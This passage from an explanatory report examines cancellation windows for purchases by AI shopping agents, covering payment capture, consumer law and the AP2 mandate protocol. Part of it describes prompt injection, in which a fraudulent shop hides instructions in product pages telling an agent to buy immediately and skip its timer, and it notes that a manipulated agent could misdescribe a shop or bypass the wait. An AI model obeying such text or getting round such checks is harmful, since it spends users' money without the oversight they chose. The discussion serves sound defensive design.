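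The policies cost banks an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention, claims handling and other work. Frontier Economics estimated that scams fell by about 34,800 cases a year. Even if the policies caused the whole fall, each avoided case cost the banks about £1,300 to £1,600, compared with an average saving of about £2,100. That would be far too expensive for a $300 espresso machine, so a shopping agent can't use the whole British approach, including specialist staff on the phone, for ordinary flagged purchases.

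### Asking somebody the fraudster hasn't reached

Confirmation prompts and delay-and-cancel windows both fail when a fraudster is coaching the victim, who approves the prompt or lets the window run out. In the cost model, *a* is close to 1 and *d* is close to 0, so both designs let nearly every bad payment through, and it makes little difference whether a payment goes ahead when the user doesn't respond. India's trusted person and the British banks' specialists might do better because the fraudster isn't talking to them.

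When an AI agent shops, the user may already be in much the same position as the trusted person in India. If a fraudulent shop attracts the agent with a low price and invented reviews, it has deceived the agent without pressuring the user, who can read the notice with no reason to defend the choice. The bank evidence on coached victims therefore understates how well a delay would work for this kind of purchase, provided that the notice shows what the user needs to judge the shop and doesn't just repeat the agent's reasons for picking it.

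A confirmation prompt or delay window addressed to the user would not help much if a fraudster has already deceived them. A user who believes a caller's story about a frozen account might tell the agent to buy $2,000 of gift cards, and would then ignore any notice about the purchase. A user who worried about this could nominate a relative to approve flagged purchases above a certain amount, as RBI proposes for bank transfers. They would want to set the limit high enough that ordinary purchases, such as a coffee machine, didn't need the relative's approval.

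## Which purchases can still be cancelled after the order is placed?

After an agent places an order, the user's chance of getting the money back depends on what the agent bought and how it paid. A card payment for an espresso machine may be easy to cancel for a day or two, but $2,000 spent on gift cards may be unrecoverable as soon as the shop emails the codes.

### What cancelling costs at each stage

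A card payment has two steps. In authorisation, the shop asks the user's bank to reserve the money. In capture, the shop collects it. A shop can do both as soon as the agent orders, or it can authorise the payment then and capture it when the machine is ready to ship. If the shop waits, the stages look like this:

| Stage | How the user gets the money back | What it costs, and who pays |
|---|---|---|
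| The agent hasn't ordered yet | The user still has it | Nothing |
| The bank has authorised the payment | The shop cancels the authorisation | The shop pays no fee, but the user may wait for the bank to free the money |
| The shop has captured the payment | The shop refunds it | The shop loses its processing fee |
| The parcel is on its way | The shop recalls the parcel, or the user sends it back | The shop loses the fee and the delivery cost, and the user may owe return postage |
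| The user has the machine | The user returns it | The same, plus any loss in the machine's value |
| The shop won't give a refund | The user disputes the payment with the card issuer | The shop if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |

The cost of cancelling first jumps when the shop captures the payment, meaning it collects the money that the customer's bank has authorized. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, charges nothing to cancel a payment before capture, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*. After capture, Stripe keeps its processing fee even if the shop refunds the customer. If the fee were 3%, the shop would lose $9 on a $300 purchase. The customer also waits about five to ten business days for the refund. Stripe recommends later capture to shops that give many refunds soon after purchase, so a shop may have its own reasons to allow a short cancellation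 period.

A refund also depends on the shop having the money. If its Stripe balance is too low, a card refund stays pending until the shop adds funds, which a fraudulent shop won't do.

The user's fallback is a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes a disputed payback back from the shop through the shop's bank. Quartz reported that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, about a third more than in 2019. But a chargeback isn't a general right to change one's mind. *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a summary of one Visa rule by the software company Quavo, explains that the customer must have cancelled or returned the purchase without getting a refund. The shop must also have failed to disclose or follow its own returns policy, unless European law gives the customer a right to cancel. After a return, the issuer must normally wait 15 days before starting the dispute.

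A customer whose machine never arrives has a different and usually stronger complaint. A buyer who paid by credit card and disputes the charge in time may get the money back after a few weeks, whereas the cost model's example assumed that a buyer loses the full $300 to a fraudulent shop.

### Authorising now and capturing later

Since April 2024, Visa has given merchants up to ten days after authorisation to collect online payments that the cardholder starts, and up to five days for payments that the merchant starts, such as subscription renewals, according to its *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023). A merchant that collects the money late risks a dispute.

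According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, shops have seven days to collect money held on a customer's card for most online payments, and four days and 18 hours for Visa payments that the merchant starts. If the shop doesn't collect the money in time, the payment is cancelled and the customer keeps the money. Stripe and the card networks classify each payment partly by signs that the cardholder took part, so an order that an agent places overnight with a saved Visa card might get the shorter limit.

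Either limit is long enough for a 24-hour window. Some shops can hold money for up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment*. For most types of shop, a longer hold on a Visa card costs an extra 0.08%, or 24 cents on the espresso machine. But many card networks allow longer holds only when the shop doesn't yet know the final amount, as with a hotel stay, so shops can't freely use them to give customers a month to reconsider.

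The customer can't spend the held money during the cancellation window. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance gives the example of someone with $200 in a current account and a $100 hold on their debit card, which leaves only $100 available. On a credit card, the hold uses up part of the credit limit. A user with $350 in the bank could therefore have a card declined at the supermarket because of a hold for a coffee machine they might still cancel. Cancelling may not end the hold immediately, because some banks keep it until it expires or the shop sends a release.

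Stripe is testing a feature that comes close to a delay-and-cancel window. The shop chooses a delay and can cancel the payment until Stripe captures it when the delay ends. However, if the authorisation would expire before then, Stripe captures the payment about six hours before expiry. If a shop promises seven days to cancel but the authorisation lasts only four days and 18 hours, Stripe would collect the money after about four and a half days, and a customer who cancelled on day six would need a refund.

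With delayed capture, the shop also controls when the payment is taken. The *Authorize and Capture Guide* for WooCommerce's online-shop software warns that, in some configurations, the software captures AI agents' orders automatically even if the shop has chosen to capture later. A fraudulent shop will take the money as soon as it can. Delayed capture is therefore useful for catching honest mistakes, but if a rule flagged the purchase because the shop was unfamiliar, the cancellation window should end before the agent gives that shop any payment details.

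### Points of no return by type of purchase

Shops set many of these deadlines themselves, so the table gives typical cases, not rules.

| Purchase | Usual point of no return | What the user can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped goods | When the shop packs or ships the order | Returning the goods |
| Custom goods | When the maker starts work | Complaining if the goods are faulty |
| Flights | 24 hours after booking, where the US airline rule gives a refund | Asking for whatever credit or refund the fare allows |
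| Event tickets | At purchase | Reselling them, or getting a refund if the organiser cancels |
| Digital goods | When the download starts or the code arrives | Relying on the seller's refund policy |
| Subscriptions | At each renewal | Stopping later payments |
| Instant bank transfers | Within seconds | Asking the bank or the recipient to return the money |
| Stablecoin payments | When the network confirms the payment | Asking the recipient to return the money |

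A user who misses the deadline to cancel an order for shipped goods usually has to pay return postage, but one who misses it for a bank transfer may lose the whole amount, since banks recover little of what customers send to scammers. A delay before payment is therefore much more useful for a transfer than for a parcel the user can send back.

Event tickets are particularly awkward because they may sell out while the agent waits, but the user probably can't cancel once it has bought them. The agent could avoid much of this problem by asking about dates, seats and prices before the tickets go on sale.

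A subscription's first payment may be small, with most of the cost coming from renewals. A notice before each renewal gives the user more chances to object than a single window before the first payment. In the US, a customer can also stop a regular debit from their account by telling their bank at least three business days before it is due. Stopping the payment doesn't necessarily end the contract.

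### The US airline rule

A US federal regulation requires airlines to let customers hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours if they book a week or more before departure. The rule was still in force on 9 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, the government's online copy of the regulation.

The Department of Transportation was loosening other airline rules that month. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) describes three actions, none of which changes the 24-hour rule. Another proposal would narrow the definition of a cancelled flight for refund claims, but it concerns cancellations by the airline, not the passenger.

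The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains that airlines need to offer only one of the two options, a free hold or free cancellation. If the customer does nothing during a free hold, they don't get the ticket, just as with an unanswered confirmation prompt. Free cancellation works like a delay-and-cancel window, so a customer who does nothing keeps the ticket and pays for it. An agent needs to check which option the airline offers before it books, because if it pays an airline that offers only the hold, the user may have no free way to cancel.

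Either option lets an agent secure the fare first, so the user can take a day to decide without risking a price rise. In the cost model's example, removing the cost of waiting lowers a window's expected cost from $4.40 to $3.42 per flagged purchase.

The rule has large gaps, though. It doesn't cover last-minute bookings, such as a flight home this weekend, or tickets from online travel agencies and other third-party agents, although they can offer something similar. If an AI agent books on the airline's own website in the user's name, there is a good case that the rule covers the booking. If the company behind the agent sells the ticket itself, it looks much more like a travel agency, even though the user might see the same chat window in both cases.

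Even when the rule applies, the airline doesn't have to correct a misspelt name or change the date for free. The user may have to cancel and book again, and the fare may have gone up by then.

### The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal

Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start at delivery, whereas the three days under the American doorstep-sales rule usually ran out before the product arrived. A buyer in Lyon who finds that a new espresso machine is too tall to fit under the shelf can therefore send it back. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays the return postage.

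The main exceptions to the right to withdraw are purchases that become irreversible soonest. According to an article on Mondaq, buyers can't withdraw from contracts for custom-made goods, perishable goods or certain hotel bookings. The EU directive also excludes plane tickets and events on a fixed date, such as concerts. For a download, the right ends when the download begins, if the buyer has agreed to start immediately and acknowledged losing the right. An agent that gives this consent to finish its task sooner may give up the user's 14 days to withdraw. It should ask the user first, or at least disclose the loss in the notice.

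Consumers who wanted to use their right of withdrawal often had to search for forms, draft emails or get through a complicated customer-support system, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a prominent withdrawal function, usually called a withdrawal button, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). The requirement also covers sellers outside the EU that target consumers there.

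The withdrawal button creates no new right to cancel. In Germany, for example, sellers need it only for contracts that already carry a right of withdrawal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law*. European law has also added a confirmation prompt to cancelling. The customer states that they want to withdraw and then confirms it, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*.

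A standard withdrawal button should make it easier for agents to cancel too. An agent could watch for the delivery, ask the user whether the machine fits, and withdraw from the contract if it doesn't. Few people use cancellation rights unprompted, so a question on the day the parcel arrives might do more good than another notice before the order. The button won't help with a fraudulent shop, which can display it and ignore any withdrawals.

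### Making stablecoin payments reversible

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. As with Bitcoin, no card issuer can reverse a stablecoin payment. The developer guide from Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, shows that a recipient who agrees to a refund has to send the money back as a separate step.

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) offers an alternative based on escrow, where neither side has the money until the deal is done. The customer pays into a smart contract, which records the shop's address, a refund address and the amount, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments*. If the goods don't arrive, the customer can ask the shop for a refund or take the dispute to an arbiter. The arbiter can't send the money to just any address, which limits the damage a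 dishonest one could do.

The contract can also lock up the money for a set period. If it did so until a few days after the espresso machine was due, the buyer would have time to notice that it hadn't come. A delay-and-cancel window that ends before the order is placed can't do that. But someone has to judge whether the parcel arrived and whether the machine matched its description, which is much harder for software than checking a timer. The shop also has to wait for its money.

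Crowdfund Insider's *Circle Introduces Refund Protocol* lists other difficulties that Circle acknowledges. Managing each payment separately costs more in network fees than an ordinary transfer. Customers who keep their coins with an exchange may find it hard to name a refund address. The money earns nothing while it is locked, and the legal status of these dispute procedures is unclear in many countries.

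The blogger kkonrad points out in *No one is touching ERC-20* that the scheme is optional and ordinary USDC transfers stay as they are, so a fraudulent shop would presumably ask for an ordinary transfer. An agent could refuse to pay unfamiliar shops in stablecoins unless they accept escrow, though some honest shops would then lose the sale.

### If nobody cancels, has the user agreed?

Suppose the window closes, the agent buys a machine, and the user complains a week later. The bank or the shop might reply that the user was notified and did nothing. That silence matters more if the user says they never authorised the payment than if the machine never arrived, because they can dispute a charge for non-delivery whether or not they approved the order.

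Under Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the account holder made it without actual authority and the account holder got no benefit from it. If the account holder gave someone the card or login, that person's payments generally don't count as unauthorised until the account holder tells the bank to stop accepting them. Someone who gives an agent a card and asks it to buy an espresso machine would therefore have difficulty claiming that the purchase was unauthorised, even if they never saw the notice.

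If a payment was unauthorised, US law typically limits the user's loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an article on AI purchases by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The debit limit depends on prompt reporting, and a user who doesn't report an unauthorised debit within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose more through later thefts. But the bank can't use a customer's carelessness as a reason to raise these limits. If a thief takes over the agent and buys a laptop, the user shouldn't lose the protection because they slept through a cancellation notice.

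The harder case is an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Suppose the user told it never to buy from unfamiliar shops, but it sent them a notice about an order from one. In US agency law, silence can count as consent if the person knows what their agent is about to do and would be expected to object. By that reasoning, a user who read the notice and ignored it has a weaker case than one who never opened it. The company behind the agent may only be able to prove that it sent the notice, so recording whether the user opened it would help both sides.

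That is an argument by analogy, because the rules are about human agents. Courts had not yet applied them to autonomous AI systems when Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers wrote their article. The lawyers expected disputes to depend on whether the AI agent stayed within the authority the user gave it.

### Sales that treat silence as a yes

Under contract law, silence generally isn't acceptance. A seller can't write "you have bought this unless you reply by Friday" and then send a bill. Exceptions include cases where the two sides have agreed to treat silence as acceptance or have done so before. A user who switched on delay-and-cancel windows in an agent's settings has probably agreed to this. A user whose agent introduced the windows in an update has a stronger argument that they didn't agree.

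For decades, book clubs have announced each selection in advance and sent it unless the member declined. A Federal Trade Commission rule from 1973 requires these clubs to explain the terms in advance and give members at least ten days to decline. If the announcement arrives too late for that, or never arrives, the member can return the book for full credit and the club pays the postage. If an AI agent's notice of a pending purchase is lost, however, the user bears the cost unless the company behind the agent promises otherwise.

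The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US law, covers online sales in which the seller treats silence as acceptance. The seller must disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The law fits retailers that run their own shopping agents, as Amazon does, better than it fits independent agents, because when an independent agent's timer runs out, it places an ordinary order and the shop never learns that the user was silent.

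Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The Act also lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with somebody else's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

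This would help someone who typed 11 instead of 1 at a checkout with no review page. It fits an agent's mistake poorly, because the user's own software made the error. A cancellation window may even weaken the user's position, since it arguably provides the chance to correct errors that the Act calls for. A court might still decide that a notice sent at 3 a.m. with a two-hour deadline did not give the user a real chance to correct the error.

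### Purchases that are allowed but useless

Card networks have begun to write their own rules for agents. Visa released a framework for automated purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The framework holds cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as though they had made them personally, if *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, describes it correctly. But American Express has committed to covering mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Users could find it easier to choose a card that covers an agent's mistakes than to argue about whether they consented to a purchase.

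TinyFish retells an example from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The ticket is useless, but the passenger has little to dispute because the card is valid and the agent followed its instructions. The 24-hour airline rule could let this passenger cancel if the agent had booked at least a week ahead, directly with an airline that offers refunds. The passenger would still have to spot the short connection within a day, so the purchase notice should list the layover as well as the price.

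## How can a delay be built into an AI agent's checkout?

Amazon's Auto Buy is the closest thing to a delay-and-cancel window that shoppers can already use. It orders a product once the price falls to a level the shopper has set. Modern Retail reported that Amazon's assistant checks the price every 30 minutes. Amazon places the order before notifying the shopper, who then has 24 hours to cancel, whereas the espresso buyer is notified before the order is placed.

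Amazon can order first because it controls nearly every step. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026) writes in *Amazon*, a post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals, that Auto Buy works only for items "Fulfilled by Amazon", which Amazon stores and ships itself even if another company sells them. Amazon can therefore keep the parcel in its warehouse until the 24 hours are up. Buyers normally get much less time to cancel. According to Amazon's *Order cancellations*, a help page for sellers in Europe, buyers can cancel an order themselves within 30 minutes but must ask the seller after that.

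Auto Buy is also limited to members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, who can have one active request per product, for one unit. EcomCrew, a trade site for online sellers, lists the same restrictions. The one-unit cap limits the loss from a forgotten request. But Cobalt_Blue_FF adds that a shopper can have 200 requests active at once, and prices tend to fall together. Somebody with dozens of requests could get dozens of notices on Black Friday.

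The 24-hour window applies to every Auto Buy order, not only flagged purchases. That suits Auto Buy because shoppers may have forgotten their requests, but a general shopping agent would be much more annoying if it delayed every purchase, including everyday items like milk.

Amazon reports that customers save an average of 20% per Auto Buy purchase, but its announcement doesn't include a cancellation rate. It would be useful to compare cancellations with later returns of the same products. If shoppers return far more than they cancel, they are not catching many of the purchases they regret within the 24-hour cancellation window.

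### Most agents still ask first

OpenAI and Meta both use confirmation prompts. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, pay through a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The agent receives a payment token instead of the card number. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so it may eventually stop asking about every purchase.

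Meta's agent, Muse, can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app. But the user must approve each purchase at checkout, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

Amazon still requires shoppers to approve each purchase when its Buy for Me feature orders from other companies' websites, Modern Retail reports. Amazon may have several reasons for this, but the requirement is sensible because Amazon can't guarantee 24 hours to cancel those orders the way it can for orders in its own warehouse.

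These prompts treat routine and unusual purchases alike. That is probably tolerable for someone who buys a few things a month through an agent. If the agent takes over the weekly shopping, the user could develop approval fatigue. A fingerprint scan proves only that the user was present, not that they read the order.

### The states of a delayed purchase

To add a window, a system needs to track each flagged purchase through a fixed series of states:

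| State | What happens | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | A rule or model marks the order as unusual, and the agent stops | Reserved, or refused if the user has forbidden such purchases |
| Reserved | The system records the exact order and asks the shop to hold the price and stock | Notified |
| Notified | The notice reaches the user's phone and the timer starts | Waiting, or a confirmation prompt if the notice doesn't arrive |
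| Waiting | The user can cancel, and the agent can't buy a substitute elsewhere | Committed, cancelled, or back to reserved if the offer changes |
| Committed | The system releases the payment and the shop receives the order | Delivery, then a return or refund if necessary |
| Cancelled | The system closes the order permanently | A new search, if the user wants one |

"Reserved" refers to the offer, not the money, because an unfamiliar shop shouldn't get payment details before the window ends. Some shops won't hold a price or an item without payment. In that case, the system can only record the offer, which may no longer be available when the window ends.

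The timer should start when the phone receives the notice. If it starts when the system sends the notice, a user whose phone is off for six hours loses six hours of the window without knowing it.

A user may tap "cancel" just as the system is placing the order. If the app shows "cancelled" immediately, another server may still complete the purchase, leaving the user with the false belief that it was stopped. To prevent this, a single database record should determine the outcome. It should be set only once, to either "committed" or "cancelled", and the app should confirm the cancellation only after checking it.

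If the shop's website stops responding after the system sends an order, the system may try again and buy the same item twice. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to the order, so that the shop recognises the second attempt as a repeat.

### If the offer changes during the wait

A user who stays silent has, at most, accepted what the notice described. If the notice gave a price of $300 and the system pays $340, the user hasn't accepted the purchase. The final order must also match the notice on the product, the shop, the delivery date and any terms that affect the cost of a return.

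A lower price is harmless, so the system can go ahead. If the price has risen, the system should return the order to the reserved state, send a new notice and restart the full window. If the machine sells out, the system should cancel the order and tell the user rather than substitute a similar machine from the same shop, which may be two inches taller. The agent can propose the substitute as a separate purchase.

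Strict matching could annoy users if the delivery charge changes by a few cents. The notice can allow for small changes by stating a maximum, such as "no more than $305 including delivery". If a shop raises its price every evening, the user could get a new notice each day and the order could wait indefinitely. The system should therefore switch to a confirmation prompt after the delay has restarted once.

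### Holding an action or reversing it

Researchers who build agents have mostly let the agent act and then undone its mistakes, rather than delaying the action. *GoEX* (2024), an early example by Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that people judge an agent's action after seeing the result, as long as the software can undo the action or limit the damage. For instance, when the agent sends a Slack message, a language model also drafts the command to delete it. For databases, the software can leave a change uncommitted until the user accepts it, which is closer to holding a purchase.

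*SagaLLM* (2025), by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, borrows an older database technique called a saga. Each step in a plan has a compensating step, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the steps it has already completed. An agent planning a trip could cancel the hotel if it can't get a flight.

Compensating for a purchase is harder, because a refund needs the shop's help. But the two approaches can work together. The agent can fill a basket, compare delivery costs and ask the shop to hold the machine right away, since it can reverse those steps by itself, and make only the payment wait for the timer.

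### Who should run the timer?

The agent, the wallet, the card issuer or the merchant could each run the timer, and each controls a different part of the purchase.

| Who runs the timer | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The order, before it reaches the shop | A faulty or manipulated agent can skip the wait |
| Wallet | Any payment that needs the wallet's approval | The agent may be able to use a card saved with the shop |
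| Card issuer | Any payment on that card | The issuer usually sees the shop and the amount but not the product |
| Merchant | Packing and shipping, even after the order | A dishonest shop can ignore the timer |

The easiest place to put the delay is in the agent itself. *Intent Mandates*, documentation from Abbababa, a small vendor of shopping tools for agents, includes a mandate to buy a laptop if the price falls to $899. Under this mandate, the agent must notify the user and wait 300 seconds before buying. The mandate also has a setting to cancel if the price rises.

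In Abbababa's sample code, the agent checks the price, sends a message saying it will buy in five minutes, pauses, and then orders at the price it found earlier. The code never rechecks the price or looks for a cancellation. Abbababa's server might catch a price change or a cancellation, since users can revoke a mandate at any time. If the agent crashes during the pause, it buys nothing.

Five minutes is also too short for most people to deal with a phone notification, judging by the reply times Scerri and colleagues measured.

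A more serious problem is that the agent is timing itself. Shopping agents read product pages and reviews, and a fraudulent shop can hide instructions in that text, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that obeys an instruction to buy immediately will ignore its own timer, so the timer has to run in ordinary software that the agent can't alter. The agent may ask for a longer wait but not a shorter one, and it shouldn't be able to cancel the notice or mark it as read. This matters more as agents gain access to personal accounts. If an agent such as Muse can read and archive the user's email, an emailed notice is a poor choice. As with vaults, cancelling and spending should need different credentials.

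A wallet can better enforce the wait because the agent can't pay without it. ChatGPT Wallet already controls the agent's access to the card, and OpenAI could replace the fingerprint scan with a timer for some purchases. That would protect the user from a manipulated agent, but less well from OpenAI's own mistakes, since OpenAI provides both the agent and the wallet.

A card issuer could cover purchases that bypass the wallet. But shops expect an answer to a card payment within seconds, so the issuer can't hold the payment until tomorrow evening. It would have to decline the payment, notify the customer, and accept a second attempt after the deadline. The notice could include the shop's name but probably not the machine's height.

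Merchants can stop the parcel itself, as Amazon does for Auto Buy. Other sellers on Amazon can set a period in which buyers can cancel without the seller's help. An Amazon employee explained in *Does anyone use the Buyer Auto-Cancellation Window?*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, that the buyer loses this option once the seller confirms shipment, even if an hour remains in a two-hour period. The seller can therefore shorten the buyer's time to cancel.

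A merchant also gains when nobody cancels. Several people who replied to Cobalt_Blue_FF suspected, without offering evidence, that Amazon might lower a price just long enough to trigger Auto Buy orders, and one wanted an independent service to run the feature. A company that sets the price, places the order and runs the timer has more opportunity to misuse the timer than a wallet provider that gets the same fee from every shop.

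In the espresso machine example, the agent's company should write the rules for flagging purchases, because it knows what the user asked for. The wallet should hold the payment. A delay at the shop would also help if the shop is honest, but the purchase was flagged because nobody knows whether the shop is honest.

### What AP2 can record

To split the work this way, the companies must exchange reliable records of what the user allowed. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025, and its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. In version 0.2, signed mandates record the user's permission, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

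A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the wallet and the companies that process the payment. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions in advance, such as acceptable products, allowed shops or a maximum price. A closed mandate covers one finished order.

If the user is present, they see the finished order and sign the closed mandates, which amounts to a confirmation prompt. If they are away, they sign open mandates first, and the agent later signs closed ones that must meet the conditions in the open ones. The documentation's example is buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which is much like an Auto Buy request.

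A request like "Replace my espresso machine" is harder to authorize in advance because the user can't list acceptable machines or shops before the agent has looked for them. The user could sign a mandate that sets only a maximum price, but AP2 lets a merchant ask the user to come back and confirm if the request doesn't name a specific product.

An AP2 payment mandate can postpone a payment by including an execution date, and an open mandate can require that date to fall within a certain range. A user could rule out any payment before six tomorrow evening, for example, but they would have to set that time when signing the mandate, before the agent has found a machine. If the agent takes three days to find one, that time will have passed and the agent can pay at once. A delay-and-cancel window has to start from the notice, and the mandates in version 0.2 have no field for a notice or a cancellation.

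Developers can define their own conditions by giving each one a name, a set of fields and a rule for checking it. A "wait after notice" condition could require the wallet to sign a statement that the notice reached the user at a certain time and that the user hadn't cancelled by the deadline. A shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet, and can then ask the user to approve the order directly. Older software would therefore replace the delay with a confirmation prompt instead of making the purchase immediately.

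AP2 also requires the merchant to check that the closed mandate matches its latest version of the order, so a mandate for a $300 machine won't work once the price is $340. But if the open mandate allows up to $400, the agent can sign a new closed mandate for $340, which will pass every check even though the notice showed $300. So the wallet has to compare the final order with the notice as well as with the user's original limits.

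Cancellation is the least developed part. AP2's documentation recommends that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates and notify them even when acting alone. But AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker, because they consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection. A cancel button should therefore not depend on the agent. It belongs in what AP2 calls the trusted surface, the part of an app or wallet that shows the user an order and collects their consent, which AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run. The credential format behind AP2's mandates has an optional status field that could mark a mandate as revoked, but the protocol doesn't explain how to use it for a cancelled purchase.

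A longer window also requires a mandate that lasts longer. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished, and its example mandates last an hour. A mandate for the espresso machine would have to last the whole search plus another day. That gives a manipulated agent more time to misuse it, although the maximum price still limits the loss.

(Abbababa's documentation also uses the name AP2, but for something it calls the Agent Purchase Protocol. Its 300-second notice isn't part of the protocol described here.)

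### A window for the espresso machine

Suppose the agent finds the $300 machine on Wednesday and the notice reaches the user at seven that evening. The user is awake until eleven and gets up at seven the next morning. Assume that people take three waking hours on average to deal with a shopping notice, that those who do so in time catch 48% of bad purchases, and that each day of waiting costs a dollar. With the cost model's other example values, four possible deadlines compare as follows:

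| Deadline | Bad purchases cancelled | Expected cost per flagged purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 11 p.m. | 35% | $4.34 |
| Thursday, noon | 46% | $4.25 |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | 48% | $4.37 |
| Thursday, 9 p.m. | 48% | $4.48 |

Noon is the cheapest option, but the options differ by at most 23 cents, and the three-hour average is a guess. Practical details can easily matter more. For example, the user has to be at home with a tape measure to check whether the machine fits. Someone who first reads the notice at work on Thursday can't do that by noon, and perhaps not by six.

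A nine o'clock deadline gives them a second evening at home. In the model, it costs 11 cents more than a six o'clock deadline, so it is worthwhile if it raises the share of bad purchases cancelled by about two percentage points. The true cost may be lower, because many shops wouldn't pack an order placed at six until the next morning.

The notice might read:

> **Buying Thursday at 9 p.m. unless you cancel: espresso machine, $300, from Northgate Coffee (new shop)**
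>
> Height: 16 inches. Measure the space where it will go.
>
> You have never bought from Northgate Coffee. The shop says it accepts returns within 30 days; you would pay about $30 in postage.
>
> Your card has not been charged.
>
> Cancel and keep looking | Cancel and stop | Buy now

The first line of the notice gives the deadline, the price and the reason for the flag, because a locked phone may show only that line. The height comes next because it is the detail most likely to reveal an honest mistake. The return policy is only the shop's own claim, so the notice labels it that way.

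The wallet should fill in these details from the recorded order, not from the agent's description, because a manipulated agent could call the shop "highly trusted" or leave out that it is new. For the same reason, the wallet should check its own payment records to see whether the user has bought there before.

There are two cancel buttons because a user who rejects this coffee machine may still want another. With only one button, the agent might give up on the errand or come back with another machine the user doesn't want. "Buy now" lets a user who is happy with the choice skip the delay. It should require a fingerprint so that the agent can't press the button itself and bypass the timer.

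The wallet could also send a reminder at six on Thursday, but only to users who haven't opened the notice. If the reminder costs 10 cents, like the first notice, it has to raise the share of bad purchases cancelled by at least 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

At nine on Thursday, the wallet checks that the user hasn't cancelled and retrieves the shop's current offer. If the machine still costs $300 or less and nothing else has changed, the wallet releases the payment and the agent places the order. If the price has gone up to $340, the wallet does not release the payment, and the user gets a new notice with a deadline on Friday night.

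## When does a cancellation window fail?

The espresso buyer's window runs from seven on Wednesday evening to nine on Thursday. It protects them only if they see the notice and can tell from it that something is wrong. The machine also has to stay on sale until the deadline, and tapping "cancel" has to stop the payment. Any of these conditions can fail by accident, and a thief can make some of them fail deliberately.

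### The user never sees the notice

If the user is asleep when the notice arrives, a deadline that leaves plenty of waking hours solves the problem. Long flights and hospital stays are harder because the wallet doesn't detect them. With the cost model's example values, a window costs about $7.08 per flagged purchase when the user can't be reached, while buying at once costs $6.00. The same orders go through either way, but the window delays them by a day. An "away" setting that stops every timer would help travellers, but it would also delay their good purchases, and someone rushed to hospital won't think to switch it on.

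Users can also miss a notice while holding their phone. According to Google's *Organize your emails into categories*, Gmail's default inbox sorts automated confirmations and reminders into an "Updates" category, but new-mail notifications cover only the "Primary" category. Gmail's AI Inbox, which picks out tasks and topics for the user, also draws only on "Primary" and skips archived messages, according to another Google help page. A notice sent only by email could therefore go unread for a day even if nobody tried to hide it.

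Fraudsters try to hide important emails through subscription bombing. They sign the victim up to thousands of newsletters and websites, and the resulting confirmation emails bury the important one. *Week 6* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, reported a growing number of cases. The buried email often confirms a large online order, which the thief sends to a generic address and quickly collects, according to the University of British Columbia's guide *Protect Yourself Against Email Bombing*.

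*Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) analysed 24 of these email floods from late 2024. Victims received an average of 1,516 emails an hour, compared with fewer than ten on a normal day. Spam filters are little help because the emails come from real companies. At one firm, more than 70% of them would have reached the inbox. In a separate case from 2024, a victim found the confirmation for a new iPhone among the emails.

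Half of the email floods came on a Friday, and none started between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The victims were company managers, so the pattern may differ for shoppers, but a cancellation notice that arrives during waking hours could still be buried. Payer and Wüest estimate that an attacker would pay about $1 to send a thousand emails, which would take the victim nearly two hours to clear.

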